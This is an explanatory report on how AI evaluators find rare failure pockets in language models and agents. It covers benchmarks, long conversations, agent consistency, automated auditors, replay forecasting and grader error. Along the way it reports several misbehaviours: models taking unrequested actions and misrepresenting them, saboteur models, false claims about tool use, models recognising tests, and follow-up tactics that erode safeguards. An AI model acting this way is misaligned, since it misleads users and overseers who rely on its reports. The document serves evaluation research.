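Computation is the harder obstacle. A computer can feasibly check 3.5 billion groups one by one, but not 5 × 10^47. Both papers link the search for a faster method to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than guessing. The two problems are related because membership in a group with an unusually high error rate is itself a rule for predicting errors. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no fast method can solve weak agnostic learning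 in every case, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes.

Searching for badly treated groups may be easier on ordinary data than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as a shortcut for this search and found that it worked well on real datasets. An evaluator can check any group the search finds by counting the system's errors on that group in fresh data. But a failing group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

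## Failure pockets in language models and AI agents

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A low average error rate can hide its failures, as it does in face recognition, but evaluators can rarely sort a language model's inputs by a recorded attribute such as age or camera. People found several of the known failure pockets only by reading the errors and noticing a pattern.

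### Errors left on nearly solved tests

Developers often retire a test once the best models get 90% to 95% of the questions right, assuming that the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using 15 older tests of skills such as arithmetic, logic and reading. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, then corrected the answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

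Flawed questions accounted for most of the models' errors on some tests but few on others. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average model made 18.8 errors on the 300 original questions but only 4.3 on the 273 left after cleaning. On a test of what pronouns refer to, cleaning only reduced the average from 16.6 errors to 15.0. Most models failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" is the coffee.

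Two kinds of error followed a pattern. Three models usually named the first of two events when asked which happened second. Another model sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. For example, when asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, it correctly calculated 737 but then answered 738. The researchers generated new questions of both kinds to confirm the patterns.

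| Model | Errors on ordinary questions | Errors in the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% (three reading tests) | over 85% (which event came second) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% (same tests) | over 85% (same) |
| Mistral Small | 10% (same tests) | over 85% (same) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | 2% (school mathematics) | 20% (division with a prime answer) |

These models are now old, and newer ones do very well on much harder tests. Scale Labs lists Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software engineering tasks. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it, the best score is about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap does not prove that incomplete instructions cause the failures. But a buyer who looked only at SWE-Bench Pro V2 would have no warning of the failures on HiL-Bench.

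Faulty benchmark questions also remain a problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found errors in all of them. Of the apparent model errors they examined, 63% were due to errors in the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years, which leaves evaluators little time to separate model errors from benchmark errors before attention moves on.

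#### Testing every case

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tests every problem up to a given size instead of a sample. A model's "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which it answers every problem correctly. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. When asked whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, it first failed at five digits, on 11000.

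Average accuracy can conceal where such errors begin. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, each got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, making about 137 errors, but the smaller model's horizon was 33 and the larger one's was 42. The horizon also depends on the wording of the question. For a 14-billion-parameter version, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts.

Sato's main tests required immediate answers without a calculator, so they overstate the risk for a system that has one. But GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether one short string of brackets was balanced, even when it could reason step by step.

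#### Pockets that depend on the prompt

Unlike multiplication problems, everyday questions have no natural order of size. A well-known example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance, which steers models towards the convenient answer despite the unstated requirement. *BrainBench* (2026) notes that one question cannot show how broad a weakness is, and sorts similar questions by the kind of trap they contain.

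A failure pocket can also depend on the instructions that come with the question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), one model's success rate on the car-wash question rose from zero to 85% with a prompt that made it reason in a set order. A company that tests a model with its own carefully written prompt may therefore miss most of the failures that its customers would get with their own prompts.

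*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply eligibility rules. Every leading model tested got all 43 scenarios right on one set of rules, but models made errors on rules with chains of exceptions. In the first round of tests, these errors always went against the applicant, with models declaring an eligible person ineligible or a covered claim not covered. The perfect result is limited evidence of reliability, because by the rule of three, 43 correct answers out of 43 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

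Several results also failed to replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test software, even though nobody had announced a new model version. A company that uses a language model over the internet may not know when its test results have gone out of date, unlike the owner of an installed face recognition algorithm.

### Invented words in transcripts

Speech recognition software can produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues studied this problem in Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. They found invented content in about 1% of transcriptions, and about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). At those rates, about 38 in every 10,000 transcriptions would contain potentially harmful or misleading inventions.

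The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Such pauses are common in aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text for speakers with aphasia than for others. Silence appears to trigger invented text. In another test that the 2026 paper cites, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. If such clips made up 1% of a company's audio, they would add only 0.4 percentage points to its average rate of invented text.

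*Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) measured Whisper large-v3's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The rate was 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for people without it, but among those with aphasia it ranged from 5.1% to 102% (added words can push it above 100%). Aphasia is too broad a category to define the pocket, because Whisper transcribes some people with aphasia quite well. *WhisperD* (2025) describes related failures for people with dementia. Whisper produced nothing when one of them spoke too quietly, and invented text when it could not make out the speech.

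*CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested a modified version of Whisper on the aphasia recordings from the Koenecke study. The model invented no harmful text but got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. Deleting words shorter than 50 milliseconds fixed the repetition. This is good evidence that developers can correct known failures, but weaker evidence that the overall failure rate is low, because a modified model can fail on recordings that the original handled correctly.

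### Long conversations

A chatbot's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so its safeguards can work at the start and fail later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when somebody first mentions intent, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks its safety rules. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also described difficulty maintaining safety over a whole conversation.

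#### Small percentages of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of a crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People each week | Share of messages |
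|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The rows also show how many people may be in difficulty, not how many received a bad answer. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. Yet even if ChatGPT answered every message with suicidal signs badly, it could still answer 99.95% of all messages well.

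The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 500 in a million messages contain them, and a detector finds 90% of those but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so an evaluator who counted every flag would report almost three times the true rate. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

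#### Later measurements

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to cause failures. The implied failure rate of less than 5% does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, and the rate could be higher in the worst kind of conversation.

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains in safe responses in long test conversations, of 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave only these relative changes. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves four in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten.

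The update also addressed risks that span several conversations. A separate model now writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, so ChatGPT can use them when a later request looks harmless by itself. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in tests of such cases rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

Outside groups have continued to report failures. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, October 2026) reported that the chatbot failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report about the alerts meant to tell parents when a teenager may be at risk.

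#### More turns or weaker safeguards

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if its safeguards never weaken. If the risk of a first unsafe answer at turn t is h_t, the chance of getting through n turns without one is

(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

If every turn carries the same 1% risk of an unsafe answer, about 10% of 11-turn conversations and 64% of 101-turn conversations will contain at least one. To establish that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, an evaluator has to show that the risk per turn rises.

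*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared conversations of these two lengths in which a simulated user kept pressing for harmful content. Safety fell as low as 15% at the greatest depth, and a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. If 15% were the share of 101-turn conversations with no unsafe answer, a constant 1.9% risk per turn would be enough to produce it.

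*TAF-MED* (2026), a medical test, shows that answers can become unsafe even in a short conversation. It ran 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who intended to treat themselves. The first answer was safe in 2,915 of them, but 1,789 of those (61.4%) later became unsafe, 1,565 at the second turn. Of the 1,350 conversations that were still safe after the second turn, 224 (17%) became unsafe at the third. The most vulnerable conversations had probably failed already, so this lower rate does not mean that the safeguards were getting stronger.

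After a safe first answer, how often the second was unsafe depended on the type of follow-up. The rate was 79.9% when the user compared their situation with other people's, 75.5% when the user framed the question as educational, and 21.5% when the user asked about obtaining the drug. An automated judge rated all the answers, so its mistakes could affect these figures, but the gap between the types is very large.

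### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to carry out a task in several steps. Developers often run an agent once on each task and report the share it completes. This average does not show whether the agent would complete the same task again.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing any task on any attempt.

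| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% on average |
| Tasks completed at least once | 80% | over 99.9% on average |

Agent A has a failure pocket of two tasks. Agent B's failures are scattered, but a company still cannot leave it unsupervised on a task that must succeed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by sorting tasks by whether an agent completes them in every run, some runs or none.

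Evaluators call the chance of succeeding k times in a row pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, they estimate it as the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. But if the true chance of success were 80% on every trial, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. Ten trials are too few to estimate pass^8 well.

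#### Two years of slow progress

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times each. They excluded 24 other customer service tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

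If p_t is the share of runs in which an agent completes task t, and there are T tasks, their measure of consistency is

(1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A would therefore score 1 even though it always fails two tasks, and Agent B would score 0.36 if its true success rates were known. Estimated from five runs, Agent B's score would be higher, about 0.49 on average, because an agent with an 80% chance of success will often complete all five by luck.

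Consistency remained low in all the models. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well an agent's confidence matched its results, improved only slightly over two years, while the models became much more capable. The researchers used the models' least random setting where possible, so some of the variation came from other sources, such as small differences in how the computers rounded numbers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

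The agents coped well with simulated technical faults, such as tool timeouts, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A test that uses only one phrasing per task can't detect this kind of failure pocket.

Five runs are also too few to show that an agent completes a task reliably, since five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Repeated failure can be more informative. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 80.9% of the work on average across 30 programming tasks, but its pass rate was only 40%. It failed all five attempts to convert one habit-tracking app to Android, completing 21% of the work on average.

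### Teams of agents

An agent may also behave differently when it works with others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other was to build a news recommender that would attract readers while avoiding misinformation.

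The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis patients the software detected, or the share of its recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the single agent scored above the team.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

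The test data contained 28 sepsis patients, so a gap of 59 points means the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of them. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's safety from the single agent's score or from the same team's result on a different task.

#### Why the teams did worse

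The researchers' main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Teams tested less often even though the study counted a run as tested if any agent tested the software, which gave nine agents more chances than one.

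Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the estimated gap was 4 points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. They also used a Claude model to read the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. That could have influenced its judgements, even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the gap.

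Mutual review did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some teams. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points, and combining this with a safety specification written by the manager raised it by 32. The combination was less effective on the news task, where it closed about 8 points of the 12-point gap between the team and the single agent.

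#### An impossible pair of goals

Both tasks had goals that nobody could achieve together. The sepsis software was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating n of the 100 patients cost an average of

500 + 35n dollars per patient

The budget allowed 14 treatments, so a team that stayed within it could detect at most half of the sepsis cases. A team that missed many patients may therefore have given more weight to the budget. This makes the study limited evidence about tasks where safety and cost don't conflict. The finding is still serious for tasks where they do, because a single agent running on the same model often made a much safer choice.

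### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

Face recognition systems and language models both fail repeatedly under particular conditions, and a good result under one condition may not carry over to another. NEC-3 ranked near the top on mugshots but 74th on kiosk photos. Similarly, Mythos Preview had a small gap on the news task but a large one on the sepsis task.

Errors can be harder to identify in language models than in face recognition, where evaluators can usually establish whether two photos show the same person. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An evaluator who reports that 2% of such answers are unsafe therefore has to explain whose judgement defines "unsafe", since another reviewer might produce a very different figure.

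NIST can also plot error rates against the age of a photo or the angle of a head. These measurements mean the same thing for every algorithm, and it is reasonable to expect the error rate for eight-year-old photos to fall between the rates for six and ten years. Conversations have no comparable list of conditions. An evaluator could sort them by topic, length, tone or the user's stated purpose and still miss the type of follow-up, which made a large difference in the medical test. Even with only six types of message, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten messages.

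The most important difference is that a language model's answers in a conversation, including its mistakes, become part of the input for its later answers. A face recognition algorithm's mistake on one photo normally has no effect on the next search. Sato notes that one wrong step in a calculation often leads to others. In *TAF-MED*, only 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn returned to a safe answer at the third.

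This also makes it harder to compare models. NIST can give every algorithm the same photographs, but two chatbots that receive the same first message may give different answers, and the user will then reply differently to each. Many tests avoid the problem by using prewritten dialogues of three to ten turns. These are easy to repeat, but they may include earlier answers that the tested model would never have given. To find failures caused by a model's own earlier answers, an evaluator has to let it continue its own conversations, usually with software playing the user.

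## Searching language models for failure pockets

Evaluators can't list every kind of conversation in advance, so they use software, often another language model, to search for the kinds a model handles badly. The table summarises five ways of doing this.

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tree | A model's result on each benchmark question | Software sorts the questions into a hierarchy of skills | Skills at which the model is weak |
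| Clustering of usage | Records of real conversations | Software groups similar conversations, and a grader counts the failures in each group | Failure rates by topic or task |
| Auditing model | A description of a situation or behaviour | One model converses with the target, and another grades the result | Scored transcripts |
| Trained prompt search | A description of a behaviour | A model learns to write ordinary-looking prompts that trigger it | Prompts, and how often each one triggers the behaviour |
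| Replay | Recent conversations with an older model | The new model writes the next reply | Forecast failure rates |

### Skill trees

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's results on an existing benchmark. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, and *EvalTree* converts these descriptions into feature vectors. K-means clustering then divides the questions into smaller and smaller groups, down to single questions. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.

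On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of questions on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

The evaluator sets a threshold for acceptable accuracy, and the software tests whether each branch falls significantly below it. If the threshold is 60%, four correct answers out of ten are weak evidence of a problem, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly about 17% of the time. Sixteen out of 40 is the same accuracy, but the same model would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The software reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches also fail the test. If a model is good at basic operations but bad at abstract algebra, the report should name abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

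The method does not correct for the number of tests, so some branches may look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked the results on held-out questions, where accuracy on the weak branches generally stayed below the threshold. Training data aimed at the weaknesses also raised a model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general, which would be unlikely if the weaknesses were chance findings.

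### Clusters of real conversations

Real conversations include situations that benchmark writers never thought of, but they rarely come with a correct answer, so an evaluator needs a grader to compare failure rates between clusters. If the grader is bad, its mistakes can look like a failure pocket in the model.

Zeng and colleagues found an apparent failure pocket in GPT-4 that came from how people voted. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, sorted them into a tree, and ranked 64 models on each branch. On a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked significantly higher than GPT-4. Many of the requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

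OpenAI has used AI judges to diagnose failures across millions of conversations. The judges identified problems that users described, problems that showed only in a change of tone, and problems that users did not appear to notice. Counting complaints would miss the last kind, so a cluster could look safe only because its users couldn't recognise a wrong answer.

AI judges can also distort the comparison by making more mistakes on some topics than others. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of conversations on every topic. The judge catches every failure, but wrongly flags 1% of conversations about crime fiction and 0.1% of those on other topics. The measured failure rates would be about 1.1% for crime fiction and 0.2% elsewhere, making crime fiction look more than five times as bad. An evaluator could discover the mistake by reading some flagged conversations from each topic. Only one in 11 of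 those about crime fiction would be real failures, compared with about half of the others.

### Auditing models

An auditing model can invent situations that have not happened yet and so can't appear in records of past use. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri starts from a "seed", a short instruction that describes a situation to explore. The auditor writes the scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

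Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target model, and had three judges score every transcript. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the chosen seeds could trigger the behaviour.

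Anthropic has since transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0, released in May, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. It also works with Bloom, a tool for measuring one behaviour in depth.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to search a language model for a particular behaviour. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and one model analyses the description and writes many scenarios that might elicit it. A second model plays out the scenarios with the target model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

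To test Bloom, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its normal version. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often as the altered one.

The choice of auditor can determine whether a search finds anything. One altered model had an "increasing pep" trait. With most auditors, it scored about 6 points higher on average than the normal model, but with GPT-5 the gap was only 1 point. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

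Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them in much the same order as the humans, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation does not measure how often the judge wrongly flags a harmless transcript. Even with perfect agreement on 40 transcripts, the judge's error rate could be as high as about 7%.

Models that try to hide their behaviour are a harder test. In an Anthropic experiment with three models made to sabotage their users' work, an automated auditor working alone exposed only one. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts. The human was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were trying to cause harm, and gave the harmless models a less than 50% chance of being saboteurs. Together, the two auditors distinguished the saboteurs from the harmless models, but three saboteurs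 are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Simulated users can also reveal which kinds of request models handle badly. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test in which users only talked about their feelings would have missed many of these failures.

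### Trained prompt search

An auditing model usually works from instructions, but researchers can also train one to find failures better. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. When that behaviour was hallucination, the prompts succeeded 85% of the time.

The searching model is normally trained by rewarding success, which is difficult when the behaviour is so rare that the model almost never succeeds. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes Transluce's solution, the propensity bound. A second model, the proposal model, supplies examples of the behaviour, and the researchers calculate how likely the target model would have been to write them.

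In a simplified version, the proposal model writes only answers that show the behaviour. Let q(y) be its probability of writing answer y, and p(y) the target's probability of giving the same answer to the prompt. If P is the target's total probability of showing the behaviour, then

log P ≥ E_q[log(p(y) / q(y))]

The right-hand side is the average over answers from the proposal model. Suppose that model writes two harmful answers equally often, and the target would give one of them once in 1,000 replies and the other once in 100,000. The ratios p/q are 0.002 and 0.00002. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating gives a bound of 0.0002, or one harmful reply in 5,000. The true rate is at least one in about 990, which is at least five times the bound. But the searching model can be trained to raise the bound even if the target never fails during the search.

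3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* reproduces the lab's summary of the 2025 experiments, which covered open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The search found previously unknown failures, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) applied automated search to six newer open-weight models and collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour and over 175,000 transcripts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about ethics in Russian. To check that a pattern was more than a single odd reply, the researchers generated many new replies to the same kind of prompt. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them.

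The search also exploited mistakes in the grading. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm. People labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the grading rules until the judge consistently agreed with the human labels. This fixes known mistakes, but agreement on transcripts used to revise the rules is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than agreement on new ones. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under test, so it may have had some of the same weaknesses it was supposed to detect.

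### Replay before release

A developer can test a new model on recent conversations between real users and an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They kept each sampled conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies, so the researchers could compare forecasts with outcomes.

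The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as failures per 100,000 replies. The researchers updated the forecasts after its release but before looking at the real results.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
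| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay software did not reproduce the real environment closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of that environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

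Replay was best at predicting large changes. Over three releases, it predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused failures before, got seven right. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every failure rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure.

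The comparison also shows that results on difficult prompts don't estimate how often users will see a failure or reliably indicate whether it is becoming more common. In GPT-5.4's system card, the document in which its developer reports test results, 16.9% of replies to difficult prompts about violence were unsafe. In real use, the rate was 13.7 per 100,000, more than 1,200 times lower. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply about extremism in the system card's tests, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

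Outside researchers can't see a developer's private records, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, so a public collection could miss the conversations that matter most.

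### When the grader is wrong

All five methods can depend on an automated grader. When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with a detector of suicidal messages. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. It would flag 90 real failures and 999 harmless transcripts.

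| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

The judge raises about ten false alarms for every real failure, and only 8% of the transcripts it flags are real failures. If half the transcripts were failures, as they might be after a successful prompt search, it would raise only about one false alarm for every 100 real failures. A judge that works well in a search can therefore be almost useless for measuring how often failures occur in ordinary use.

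In principle, an evaluator can correct for the errors. If a judge flags a share F of all transcripts, catches a share d of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the true failure rate is

(F − f) / (d − f)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct answer. But if the evaluator believed f was 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would more than double to 0.21%. At 1.1%, it would be slightly below zero. Even testing the judge on 10,000 harmless transcripts would leave a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in f, as large as the failure rate.

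Checking the flagged transcripts is usually more practical. An evaluator who read 100 of them at random would expect to find only about eight real failures, which would show that most of the flags were wrong. The evaluator also needs to check transcripts that the judge passed, because the ten missed failures are among them.

The graders in the replay study must have made far fewer false alarms than the judge in this example, because a grader that reports a failure in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies can't wrongly flag more than 4.6. But most of those reports could still be mistakes. The close match between many forecasts and outcomes does not rule this out, because the same grader checked both. If it consistently mistook a certain kind of joke for extremism, it would make the same mistake before and after release.

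### Failures that nobody described

A search usually finds only what its designers thought to look for. A skill tree cannot include a skill that the benchmark doesn't test, and Bloom measures only the behaviour that a researcher has described.

Broader searches partly answer this objection. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, including some about collusion between AI agents and some about conflicts between professional duties and ethics. In the replay study, an automated audit looked for kinds of failure that weren't on the list. Run on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

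That is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues point out that it is one example of a relatively common behaviour. They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of failure. Even if they caught every new kind that occurred at least ten times, the audit could only rule out those more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

### Prompts unlike real use

A common criticism of deliberate searches, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is that they leave it unclear how often the behaviour they find occurs in real life. The rates in *WeirdChat*, for example, measure how often a behaviour follows a particular kind of prompt, not how often people write such prompts.

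Some findings depend on a very contrived situation. *What can be learned from scary demos?* examined a test in which an AI model reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. The model's instructions included odd details, such as a separate tool for audits. When the researcher made the scenario less strange, the model stopped whistleblowing. The original result was real, but it was weak evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

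*Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from Transluce, recommends testing a wide range of conditions to isolate the ones that cause a behaviour. A failure that persists when the wording, names and setting change is more likely to occur in ordinary use.

Even a rare prompt can cause many failures when a model has many users. To estimate how many, an evaluator needs to know how often the prompt triggers a failure and how often people write it. Prompt search can provide the failure rate, but the prompt's frequency has to come from records of real use or a realistic simulation.

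### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to Longterm Wiki, the outside evaluator Apollo Research described Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested as "so strong" that it interfered with the assessment.

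Williams and colleagues compared several kinds of conversation with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and checked whether GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
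| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% |

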